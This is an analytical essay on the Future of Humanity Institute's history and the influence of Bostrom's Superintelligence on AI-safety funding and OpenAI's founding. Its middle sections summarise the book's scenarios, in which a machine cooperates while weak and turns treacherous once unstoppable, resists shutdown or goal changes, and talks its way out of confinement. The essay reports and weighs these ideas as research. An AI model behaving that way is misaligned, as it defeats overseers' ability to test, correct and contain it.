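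Bostrom accepts this kind of argument for physics, writing in the story of the easy bomb that Szilard's insight "is bound to occur to others". Historians of human extinction also give it some support. Thomas Moynihan, who worked with FHI for a time, argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that people took centuries to see extinction as a real and permanent loss. Many earlier thinkers had assumed that nature would replace whatever it lost, on this planet or on another. On this account, the idea grew out of the work of generations of astronomers, geologists and philosophers. But if people took so long to see something that now looks obvious, there is no guarantee that they will pick up an idea quickly once it is available.

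The argument is also weaker for concepts than for facts such as the existence of oxygen, because two people who classify catastrophes independently may draw the boundaries in different places. Rees asked about setbacks to civilisation, Posner about catastrophes in general and Leslie about extinction. Without Bostrom there would certainly have been a literature on the end of the world, but it might well have had no single term covering both extinction and permanent tyranny. That would have mattered only if the term changed what people did. It did at least give people who worked on asteroids, viruses and AI a reason to regard themselves as one field.

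Simultaneous discovery also needs several people working on the same problem, and in 2002 hardly anyone was working on existential risk. One reason, Bostrom later said, is that able researchers and their sponsors avoid subjects that attract cranks because they fear looking foolish, so important questions go unstudied. Sandberg recalls that people sneered at many of FHI's topics before they became respectable. He describes the institute as a stable home for such work, which researchers in the new fields often visited. Ćirković is the best-documented of these visitors.

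Having a dedicated home for existential-risk research mattered less as the field grew. By 2019 there were other institutes, journals and funders for this work, and somebody else could have made the calculation about natural extinction within a few years. FHI's early work gets some of the credit for that, because it helped to create those alternatives.

### Without FHI and without Bostrom

Without FHI there would still have been Bostrom, who had already written about the selection effects behind anthropic shadow. His 2002 paper also contains early forms of many concepts that FHI later named. In it, he worried that Australian scientists had openly published how they made a lethal mousepox virus, which is an information hazard. He also described a technology that any small group could use to destroy the biosphere, and wrote that a single breach of a ban on it could be fatal. Those two ideas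 make up most of the vulnerable world hypothesis.

Bostrom would probably have written the papers on those two subjects wherever he worked, though more slowly if he had also had to teach. The return to Martin and the later donors is only the difference between what Bostrom did at FHI and what he would have done in an ordinary university post. A world without Bostrom would have lost far more, because it would have had neither the papers of 2002 and 2003 nor an institute, but the donors can't be credited with that larger difference.

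That difference is clearest in work that needed other people. Bostrom was not an author of the papers on existential hope or natural extinction. He wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse with two colleagues, and the one on anthropic shadow with one colleague and a visitor from Belgrade. FHI's donors therefore deserve the least credit for the concepts most closely tied to his name, such as existential risk itself, and more for the less famous ones.

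### Critics of the concepts

Getting an idea earlier is a gain only if the idea is good. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) pointed out that Bostrom had defined "existential risk" in more than one way. Torres later became one of his harshest critics, and argued that people who believe in astronomical stakes can talk themselves into excusing almost any crime against the living. A passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper could support that charge. He wrote that if a state refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion failed, other states would have to use force, even if that state had not attacked anyone. He asked for no more force than necessary and suggested compensating its people. Most governments would probably say something similar about a weapon that really could end life on Earth, but the danger is that they might use force because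 they wrongly believed a technology could do so.

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field had built a contested vision of the future into its definitions. If the worst outcome is a failure to reach a technologically advanced future, then people who never wanted that future have had no say in what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from such visions. The 2002 paper's discussion of posthumans supports their complaint. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define catastrophe in terms of "value", which avoids naming a particular future but still requires somebody to decide what is valuable.

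*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises a different concept, using a point its inventors had conceded. Bostrom and colleagues had accepted that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and so revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people remember successful mavericks better than disastrous ones. They also think that scholars used to defer too much to authority, so the curse pushed them in a useful direction, and that scientists today defer less. The criticism doesn't undermine the probability model, which describes what happens when nothing else holds people back. The advice to conform is more doubtful, because somebody has to judge whether a given group is too bold or too timid.

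The vulnerable world hypothesis has the most alarming implications. Bostrom writes that a general ability to handle technologies that make mass destruction easy would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* grants that such technologies may exist but rejects the recommendation as unhelpful. In other FHI work, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example of an existential catastrophe in which a regime stays in power through mass surveillance. A government that took the hypothesis seriously might create such a regime while trying to prevent a different disaster.

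Bostrom admitted early, in his paper on information hazards, that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, because people who have a good idea are tempted to share it. He offers more hope than argument that the balance is favourable, writing that "one likes to believe" it is.

### What an earlier arrival is worth

If a concept would have appeared eventually, its value to donors is roughly

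value of the gain = value per year of having the concept × expected years gained

The following figures for information hazards are illustrative. Suppose the concept is worth £100,000 a year to society. Without FHI, there is an 80% chance that Bostrom publishes it two years later while working elsewhere, and a 20% chance that he never does and somebody else publishes it ten years later. The expected delay is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 years. Without Bostrom, the delay is ten years.

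| Illustrative case | Expected delay | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom without FHI | 3.6 years | £360,000 |
| Neither Bostrom nor FHI | 10 years | £1,000,000 |

Only the £360,000 is a return on the donors' money. More than half of it comes from the 20% chance of a long wait, so the result depends heavily on something nobody can observe. The expected gain from founding FHI is zero years for existential risk and astronomical waste, however valuable those concepts are, although FHI may have helped them spread. The gain is probably small for orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and could be large for the unilateralist's curse.

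The model gives every year of use the same value, which is unlikely to be right. A concept has no practical value until somebody faces a decision that it would change. If biologists had no use for the term "information hazard" until 2020, publishing it in 2011 instead of 2015 gained them nothing, unless they needed those years to get used to it. The value per year can also be negative. If critics are right that the vulnerable world hypothesis makes intrusive surveillance easier to defend, then every year by which FHI brought it forward did harm.

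## 2011 to 2014: how Superintelligence was written and what it argued

Bostrom's planned book on existential risk became *Superintelligence* because the chapter on AI kept growing. According to Sandberg, machines that could improve their own intelligence raised many more questions than Bostrom had expected when he began in 2009.

FHI hired two people to work on technical AI safety while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. Stuart Armstrong, who started in 2011, had already written an FHI report on how to make a machine indifferent to chosen events. Daniel Dewey joined in 2012. He had been a software engineer at Google, according to his TEDxVienna speaker biography, and had studied computer science and philosophy.

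A study group at FHI discussed Bostrom's drafts. Its subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental task a person can. The group's members also wrote papers. In one, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked whether people could make a superintelligence safe by confining it and letting it only answer questions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams that can go faster by neglecting safety, and found that the danger can grow when the teams know more about one another's progress. Bostrom used both lines of work in the book.

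### The Winter Intelligence conferences

In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI and gave the participants an early manuscript of the book. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes a long weekend at two Oxford colleges for philosophers, cognitive scientists and people working on machine intelligence. One speaker was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought. According to *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, Moshe Looks of Google suggested that enormous data sets might lead to statistical forms of intelligence very unlike the traditional idea of AI.

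In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom reported the results of a questionnaire filled in by 35 participants at a conference on AI. The median answers put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences. They were only mildly confident, at a median of 64.5%, that IBM's computer Watson would win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did. Sandberg and Bostrom warned against relying on the poll because it was small and the respondents had chosen to attend the conference.

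The second conference, in December 2012, brought FHI closer to the people trying to build AGI. They held their annual meeting in Oxford that week, and most of its roughly 150 participants also attended FHI's two days on the risks. FHI received 39 papers and accepted 11 after anonymous review. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised the event with Bostrom, wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014) that work on these risks was in danger of looking "more like theological speculation than like science". Nobody knew what form a superintelligence would take, and the usual safety proposals assumed it would be an agent with goals, which Müller thought doubtful.

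### Who paid

FHI had more money in these years than before, though much of it was tied to a subject.

| Source | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Programme on the impacts of future technology |
| A private donor | £225,000 | 2012–2014 | Supplement to the same programme |
| Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance models |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | All gifts before 2016 | Donations to FHI |

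The last figure may already include the £225,000. If FHI spent the first three sums evenly, they came to about £775,000 a year while they overlapped, compared with a total budget of about £462,000 in 2008–09. From its founding to 2016, FHI got 60% of its funding from Martin's School, and Amlin gave about as much as all the private donors combined.

The Martin money was more useful to Bostrom. It was for studying long-range technological change, a subject broad enough to include a book on superintelligence, and Armstrong and Dewey both held fellowships connected with it. But the programme also had to support much other work. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* lists *Superintelligence* alongside a book on nanotechnology by the engineer Eric Drexler, the paper on the unilateralist's curse, and studies of patents and of American cities.

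The programme's other famous result had little to do with existential risk. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how many American jobs computers could take over. They and a group of AI researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, and Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements. They used it to score 702 occupations by the skills each one needs, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. About 47% of American workers were in occupations that scored as high-risk. Frey and Osborne were estimating only what might become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, though journalists often reported the figure as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear. They did not try to predict wages, regulation or how many new jobs would appear. The School later gave this research a programme of its own. A donor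 who cared only about existential risk would count the research as a distraction, but it may have been the best thing the grant produced for the School, which wanted research that policymakers would use.

For its money, Amlin wanted research on the danger of insurers all relying on the same models. The agreement covered three full-time researchers and a project leader for three years, according to the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013). That is 12 person-years of work at £75,000 each, which would have left FHI little after salaries and overheads.

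The researchers already worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager, named them as Sandberg, Armstrong and Nick Beckstead in *Vacancy at the Future of Humanity Institute*, his advertisement for the project leader. FHI had hired Armstrong to work on AI safety and two years later assigned him to a project for an insurer. He kept publishing about AI, and the advertisement also listed the modelling of existential risks as a likely topic, so the loss was only partial. Amlin got a conference in February 2014 and, in November 2015, a white paper that a working party of 30 academics and insurance people had helped to write. The paper introduced the scoring system for systemic risk in insurance models, as described in the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). Sandberg enjoyed the work but concedes that it was not a natural fit for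 FHI, which passed it to another institute in Oxford.

Bostrom might have written some version of *Superintelligence* in an ordinary university post. He already had many of the ideas, and he could have taken others from Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The film-maker James Barrat drew on the same people for *Our Final Invention*, a popular book about the dangers of AI published in 2013, a year before Bostrom's. So the public would have had a book on the subject without FHI, but probably not one that an Oxford philosopher spent five years writing, with no teaching to do and with colleagues to criticise his drafts. Donors can therefore claim more credit for the book than for the concept of existential risk.

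### Routes to superintelligence and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom begins with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help build their nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, wants to work out how to tame an owl first. The others think finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one.

People could reach superintelligence in several ways, and Bostrom sees this as a reason to expect that one will eventually work. They could program it, copy a human brain into a computer, improve human brains biologically, connect brains to machines, or link people into better networks and organisations. He expects the biological route to be slow. He and Shulman estimate that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might add 11 or 12 IQ points, but the children would need 20 years or more to grow up. Machines have far more room to improve. A neuron fires at most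 about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Bostrom thinks AI will probably lead to superintelligence before brain emulation does.

This part of the book relies on FHI's earlier work on brain emulation and enhancement. The grants for that work therefore helped AI research more than donors could have predicted in 2010.

Once a machine is about as capable as a person, the next question is how quickly it becomes much more capable. Bostrom calls this change the takeoff. It is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He puts the speed in a simple formula:

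rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Bostrom calls the effort optimisation power and the difficulty recalcitrance. At first human engineers supply the effort. At some point the machine contributes more to its own improvement than they do, and from then on every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. The pace of improvement then depends on how the difficulty changes. For example, a machine might start at level 1, do all the work on itself, and apply effort equal to its level, with difficulty also starting at 1 and time measured in years.

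| As the machine improves, further progress becomes | Level after 1 year | Level after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Easier in proportion to its level | No limit | No limit |
| Neither easier nor harder | 2.7 | 20 |
| Harder in proportion to its level | 2 | 4 |
| Harder in proportion to the square of its level | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The same feedback gives an explosion in the top row and a slowdown in the bottom one, so self-improvement alone doesn't establish that a takeoff will be fast. Bostrom had no measurements of the difficulty and argued instead from particular cases. A programme might lack one key component and look stupid until somebody supplied it. A machine that had learned to read could quickly absorb a library. Its owners could also buy it ten or a hundred times more hardware. From cases like these he concluded that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

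The speed matters because it affects how many projects reach superintelligence at about the same time. In a slow takeoff, rivals can copy the leader, and governments have time to react. In a fast one, the leading project may get so far ahead within days that nobody can stop it, or the machine it has built, from controlling the world.

### Goals and the treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that a machine with that much power could be a threat because intelligence does not bring good values with it, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also argues that a machine with almost any goal would seek resources, better technology and greater intelligence, and would resist interference. He calls this instrumental convergence.

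Careful instructions may not help, because a machine can follow them literally in a way its makers would hate. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it does this by being amusing or useful. Once it is powerful enough, it switches to electrodes in people's facial muscles, which work better. A machine that runs a paperclip factory might turn the Earth into paperclips, much as the machine in his 2002 example turned the solar system into a calculating device.

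Bostrom argued that testing a machine while it is still weak, and releasing it only if it behaves well, would not ensure that it is safe. A machine clever enough to understand its situation would see that bad behaviour leads its makers to shut it down or change its goals. It would therefore cooperate while it was weak, whatever its goals were, and stop cooperating once nobody could prevent it, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

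Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new machine has dangerous goals, and that a safe machine always passes the test. If a dangerous machine passes only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 2%. If a dangerous machine always passes because it knows what its makers want to see, the chance after a pass is still 20%. The makers may not know whether their machine is cunning enough to fool the test. Bostrom thought years of improving safety records would make matters worse, because people who still warned of danger would look foolish.

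### The control problem

The control problem is how the builders of a superintelligence can make sure it does what they want. Bostrom divides the possible solutions into limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals.

The makers of a superintelligence could limit it by cutting it off from the outside world, rewarding it for cooperation, restricting its information or computing power, or installing tripwires that shut it down when it does something suspicious. Bostrom considers these measures useful but temporary. A machine confined to answering questions may still persuade the person asking them to let it out, and the owner of a powerful machine will always be tempted to use it for more.

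Shaping the machine's goals would last longer but is harder. Nobody has managed to define happiness or justice in ordinary language, let alone in code. The makers could give the machine modest ambitions, or start with a mind that already has decent values, such as an emulated human, and improve it. Bostrom was most interested in describing a method the machine could use to find the right goals itself. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Somebody would still have to write that instruction in a form the machine would follow.

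Bostrom argued that people had to solve these problems before the first superintelligence existed, because they might not get a second attempt, and that far too few people were working on them. He did not claim to have solved any of them himself. He also wanted AI projects to collaborate, so that none would skimp on safety to win a race.

### Praise, sales and sceptics

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in the first weekend of August 2014. Its American release was due on 1 September, according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Musk wrote that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, which was "[p]otentially more dangerous than nukes". Thousands of people shared or liked the post, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. The book became a *New York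 Times* bestseller. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended it, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology.

Musk gave no reasons, but Sam Altman did. Altman had recently taken charge of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and later became head of OpenAI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he called the book "the best thing I've seen on this topic". He also restated the idea of instrumental convergence, writing that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing an unrelated goal, much as people wash their hands without hating bacteria.

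By the end of 2020 the book had sold more than 250,000 copies, an extraordinary number for a dense book from a university press, and had come out in 31 languages. Those figures come from the University of Oxford's *AI*, another case study that the university wrote to win credit in a national assessment. It also credits the book with reaching more than seven million people, but nearly all of that total is views of Bostrom's TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube, and someone who watched a short talk did not necessarily read the book.

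Ben Goertzel, one of the AGI researchers FHI had tried to engage, was among the best-informed critics. In *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long review essay, he granted that Bostrom's arguments had some logical basis. His main complaint was that Bostrom showed a disaster was possible and then wrote as if he had shown it was likely. Goertzel also thought the danger was specific to one kind of design, a machine that maximises a fixed reward, and that Bostrom had wrongly extended it to AI in general. This is close to Müller's doubt about agents with goals. Builders might still choose the dangerous design because it worked best, which weakens the objection. Goertzel added that nearly all the core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing before or at the same time.

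The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that greater intelligence would bring anything like unlimited power. He also thought that Bostrom had made ethics look too hard. Davis argued that a superintelligence will have read everything, so its makers could name some admirable people, now dead, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bostrom would probably answer that a machine can understand an instruction without wanting to obey it, like the one in his example, which knows that nobody wants electrodes in their face.

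Other critics objected to the timing. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni took this as evidence that experts did not share Bostrom's worry. But "more than 25 years" included 2050, and Bostrom had given superintelligence only a fair chance of arriving by about then.

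## Whether Superintelligence made AI safer or brought it sooner

Most of the AI researchers in Etzioni's poll thought superintelligence was far off, but some readers of *Superintelligence* had the money to act on the book. Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly recommended it. In January 2015 Musk funded a large programme of AI safety research, and in December he and Altman launched OpenAI, the lab that later released ChatGPT. The book may therefore have made AI safer by drawing money into safety research, and brought it sooner by helping to inspire OpenAI. The return on FHI's most famous work depends on how much the book contributed to each effect, and on whether speeding up AI did harm.

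### Money for safety research

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Musk attended, and afterwards he announced a $10 million gift for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Ough describes Musk's money as the first major funding for work on AI safety. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) announced that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

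The programme paid for 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. FHI and CSER also shared a $1.5 million grant (about £1 million) from the programme for a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines.

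Musk did not mention Bostrom when he explained the gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduces. He was referring to researchers who had just signed an open letter on the subject. He had praised *Superintelligence* five months earlier, so the book probably played some part, but he had been worrying about AI since 2012 and was already an adviser to CSER. The book may have made his gift larger or earlier, but it was hardly the only cause.

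The book's effect on Open Philanthropy is better documented, because Karnofsky (2016), who made the decision, explained it in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He recalled that he had at first guessed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about AI and were not bothering to answer people who warned about it. He thought the reason might be that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent, like a route planner that suggests a journey without driving the car. He changed his view as he got to know AI researchers better, saw how people received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from Puerto Rico.

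Karnofsky was describing the reaction to the book rather than its arguments, many of which he already knew. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists conversations with the Singularity Institute and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in 2011, and further meetings with the institute in 2013 and 2014. He lacked a good answer from people who disagreed with those arguments. The book, a bestseller by an Oxford philosopher, gave experts a reason to write down their objections, which Karnofsky apparently found weaker than he had expected.

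Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and added $1,186,000 to Musk's programme. In August it recommended *Superintelligence* to readers who wanted a detailed discussion of some of the risks, and suggested two posts by the blogger Tim Urban as a shorter introduction. Urban had relied heavily on Bostrom, so people who read only the posts still encountered the book's arguments. The next year Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced a bigger "bet" on AI than on any of his other causes, though not necessarily in money. Given his earlier contacts, he would probably have taken up AI risk without the book, but perhaps a year or two later.

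The book's influence on individual researchers is harder to trace. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, describes Bostrom in *Import AI 445* as an academic who introduced many people to the ideas of superintelligence and AI risk (Clark, 2026). Clark is well placed to know, but he gives no names or numbers. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of what had influenced people working on long-term risks is better evidence on careers.

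### The founding of OpenAI

*Superintelligence* played no part in the founding of DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started in 2010, four years before the book came out. But DeepMind's history shows that a warning about AI can help to start an AI company. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm agreed to invest £1.4 million. DeepMind's founders believed that they were uniquely able to protect the world from AI because they understood the danger.

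Musk's fear of AI also came through DeepMind. Over lunch at the SpaceX factory in 2012, he told Hassabis that he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy the company, he tried to raise the money to buy it first.

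In *Complaint*, his lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, Musk (2024) traced his alarm to that same meeting with Hassabis. His lawyers also cited Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Bill Joy as having raised such fears before him, but did not mention Bostrom in their account of how OpenAI began.

Musk gave a simpler explanation in 2026, when he testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to machines, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). His own lawsuit dates that quarrel to 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out. Metz and colleagues place it at his birthday party in July 2015, which would be too late to have started the project, because Musk had agreed on 24 June to Altman's plan for a lab. The two men may have argued more than once.

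Musk's testimony needs some caution because he was asking the court to find that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had stolen a charity, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It helped his case to appear to have only ever cared about safety. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI answered that he had been happy with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The outcome did not establish what Musk's motives were in 2015.

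The link to the book is stronger for Altman. He recommended it in February 2015, in the first of two blog posts on machine intelligence. That month he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that dismissing it as impossible or very distant was "sloppy, dangerous thinking". In March he argued for government regulation. On 25 May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A month later he suggested a non-profit lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement".

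Altman proposed the lab only three months after he recommended *Superintelligence*. But he had been writing since 2014 that general AI would be the biggest development ever in technology, and the founders didn't give Bostrom as a reason for the lab in any of their 2015 planning emails.

Brockman, who did much of the early recruiting, credits a paper by Alan Turing with first interesting him in AI. He recalls that at a dinner in August 2015 Musk and Altman already had "a crisp vision of building safe AI", and that he wanted to help. If the book influenced him, it was probably through them.

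OpenAI's founders shared Bostrom's fear but ignored his advice that AI projects should collaborate. They started a competitor to DeepMind because they were afraid of one company controlling AI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, recalling Musk's concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". To prevent this, the founders wanted to spread the technology widely. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a few.

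The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked this plan within days of the launch, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). An acquaintance sent Musk the post, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever accurately summarised the worry that, if AI improves very suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". The founders had plainly considered the kind of scenario Bostrom described when they decided to continue with the plan.

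### The case that the book did net harm

The argument that *Superintelligence* did more harm than good needs four premises:

1. The book persuaded OpenAI's founders that superintelligence was coming and mattered enormously.
2. Without it, they would not have built a lab.
3. OpenAI made AI progress faster.
4. Faster progress was bad.

Altman's posts make it likely that *Superintelligence* influenced him. The case for Musk is weaker, because Hassabis had already persuaded him that AI was dangerous. A critic could reply that Musk spoke about the danger far more publicly after reading Bostrom, and that he and Altman might otherwise never have found each other. That is possible, and it would make the book one cause among several.

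It is much less clear that the founders needed the book to build a lab. They were reacting to Google, which had bought DeepMind in early 2014, before the book appeared. Altman could have argued without the book that somebody other than Google should develop advanced AI first. The lab also did not depend entirely on Musk. He gave less than $45 million, and other donors gave more than $90 million, according to OpenAI (2024). He did help to recruit Sutskever, and his lawyers insist that OpenAI would not have existed without him, but they had a reason to overstate his role because they were arguing his case.

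The critic can reasonably reply that Superintelligence helped OpenAI recruit its staff. OpenAI first offered its researchers $175,000 a year, while one of them reported a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. DeepMind prepared counteroffers on the day OpenAI launched. Altman was confident that his recruits would refuse them, because DeepMind could not offer the feeling of doing the right thing. A lab that paid so much less needed a moral purpose to attract researchers, and Bostrom had done a lot to make that purpose respectable. Without the book, Altman might still have started an AI company, but perhaps an ordinary one with a weaker team.

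There is much better evidence that OpenAI made AI progress faster. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI bet on making such models very large. The idea was not obvious even to people who followed the field. In 2022 Bill Gates told Altman and Brockman that he doubted large language models would work until one could pass an advanced school biology exam. Five months later they showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that winter, Google hurried out its own chatbot. About 15 OpenAI staff had also left to found Anthropic, another competitor, in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial.

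A defender can answer that companies would have put money into AI anyway. In 2012 Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for a company consisting of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, whose neural network recognised objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. Google won with a bid of $44 million. It later paid $650 million for DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old. With that much competition, another lab would eventually have scaled up language models if OpenAI had not. The delay might have been one year or three, but it is hard to believe it would have been ten.

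The last premise, that faster progress was bad, is the one people most often take for granted. Each month sooner that AI arrives leaves a month less to solve the control problem, and close rivals have less reason to be careful. But researchers can learn more from a real language model than from an imaginary superintelligence, and ChatGPT made politicians pay attention to AI. Some people also argue that starting early is safer, because later developers would have had far more computing power available and progress would have been more abrupt. However, rivals have kept buying more computing power since ChatGPT, so the early start may not have made progress any smoother. On balance, faster progress probably added some risk, mainly through competition.

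The overall case is respectable, but the claim that OpenAI would not have existed without the book is weak. If each of the first three premises is 60% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is only about 22%.

### The case that the book did net good

The argument that *Superintelligence* made AI safer also depends on premises that could be false. It holds only if the book brought money and people into AI safety sooner, if they were not about to arrive anyway, and if their work reduced the danger by more than any faster AI development increased it.

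Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the book led to earlier funding for AI safety, and Musk's praise is weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy became the field's largest philanthropic funder, so even a short delay in its decision would have mattered when there were very few paid researchers. Karnofsky names both the book and the January conference as influences. Critics can argue that the conference was what persuaded him, but it would have been harder to hold without a serious book on the subject.

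It is harder to show that the early work reduced the danger. Some of the best-known safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also made AI more useful. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed it partly to teach machines goals that nobody could write down. It also made chatbots polite and helpful enough to sell to millions of people, so some of the money given for safety helped speed up AI development.

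A defender of the book can still point out that a safety field takes years to build, because the first researchers need training before they can train others. A lab that suddenly has a dangerous system cannot hire experts who have not been trained yet. If the book gave the field even a one-year head start, the companies had more safety researchers to hire when language models became powerful. Nobody has measured how much safer those researchers made the models.

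### What would have filled the gap

Without Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky would have been the main author warning about superintelligence. He had already influenced DeepMind's founders, and he had most of the ideas. But he had no degree or university post, and he wrote mostly online. Karnofsky had been talking to Yudkowsky's institute for years without making AI a priority, which suggests that Yudkowsky alone would not have persuaded this funder to do so.

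Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was better placed to persuade his colleagues. In spring 2014, he, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. So a famous and well-qualified group was already raising the alarm shortly before *Superintelligence* came out. Russell did not publish his own popular book, *Human Compatible*, until 2019, but he might have written it sooner if Bostrom had not already written one.

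Hawking could attract more attention than any of them. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* cited him in January 2015 as evidence that Musk was not alone in worrying about AI. Newspapers would have carried Hawking's warnings even without *Superintelligence*. But a warning in an interview is short, and a funder who wanted to know exactly why AI might be dangerous needed a longer written explanation.

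The deep learning results of 2012 would have happened anyway. They were enough on their own to make companies spend heavily on AI, as the auction for Hinton's team shows, but they gave nobody much reason to spend on safety. The AI race had many other causes, most of them commercial, whereas concern about safety depended on a few writers and donors. Without the book's author, safety research would therefore probably have slowed more than AI.

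The comparison is limited because OpenAI's founding also depended on a few people, and a small change in any of their views could have had large effects. If the book did influence Altman, the commercial pressures on everyone else do not cancel that effect.

### Whether the book described the right machines

Much of *Superintelligence* concerns a machine whose makers gave it a final goal and probably specified it badly. Developers of today's systems instead trained a neural network to predict huge quantities of human text, then adjusted it with feedback and practice at tasks. Nobody wrote down a final goal for GPT-4. Bostrom had worried that people could not define happiness in code, but a language model learns what people mean by happiness from what they have written about it.

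Developers also skipped the stage that Bostrom spent many pages on, in which careful developers confine a machine and argue about whether to let it answer questions. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, 100 million people were using it every week. Several companies have stayed close together, though Bostrom thought one project would probably pull far ahead.

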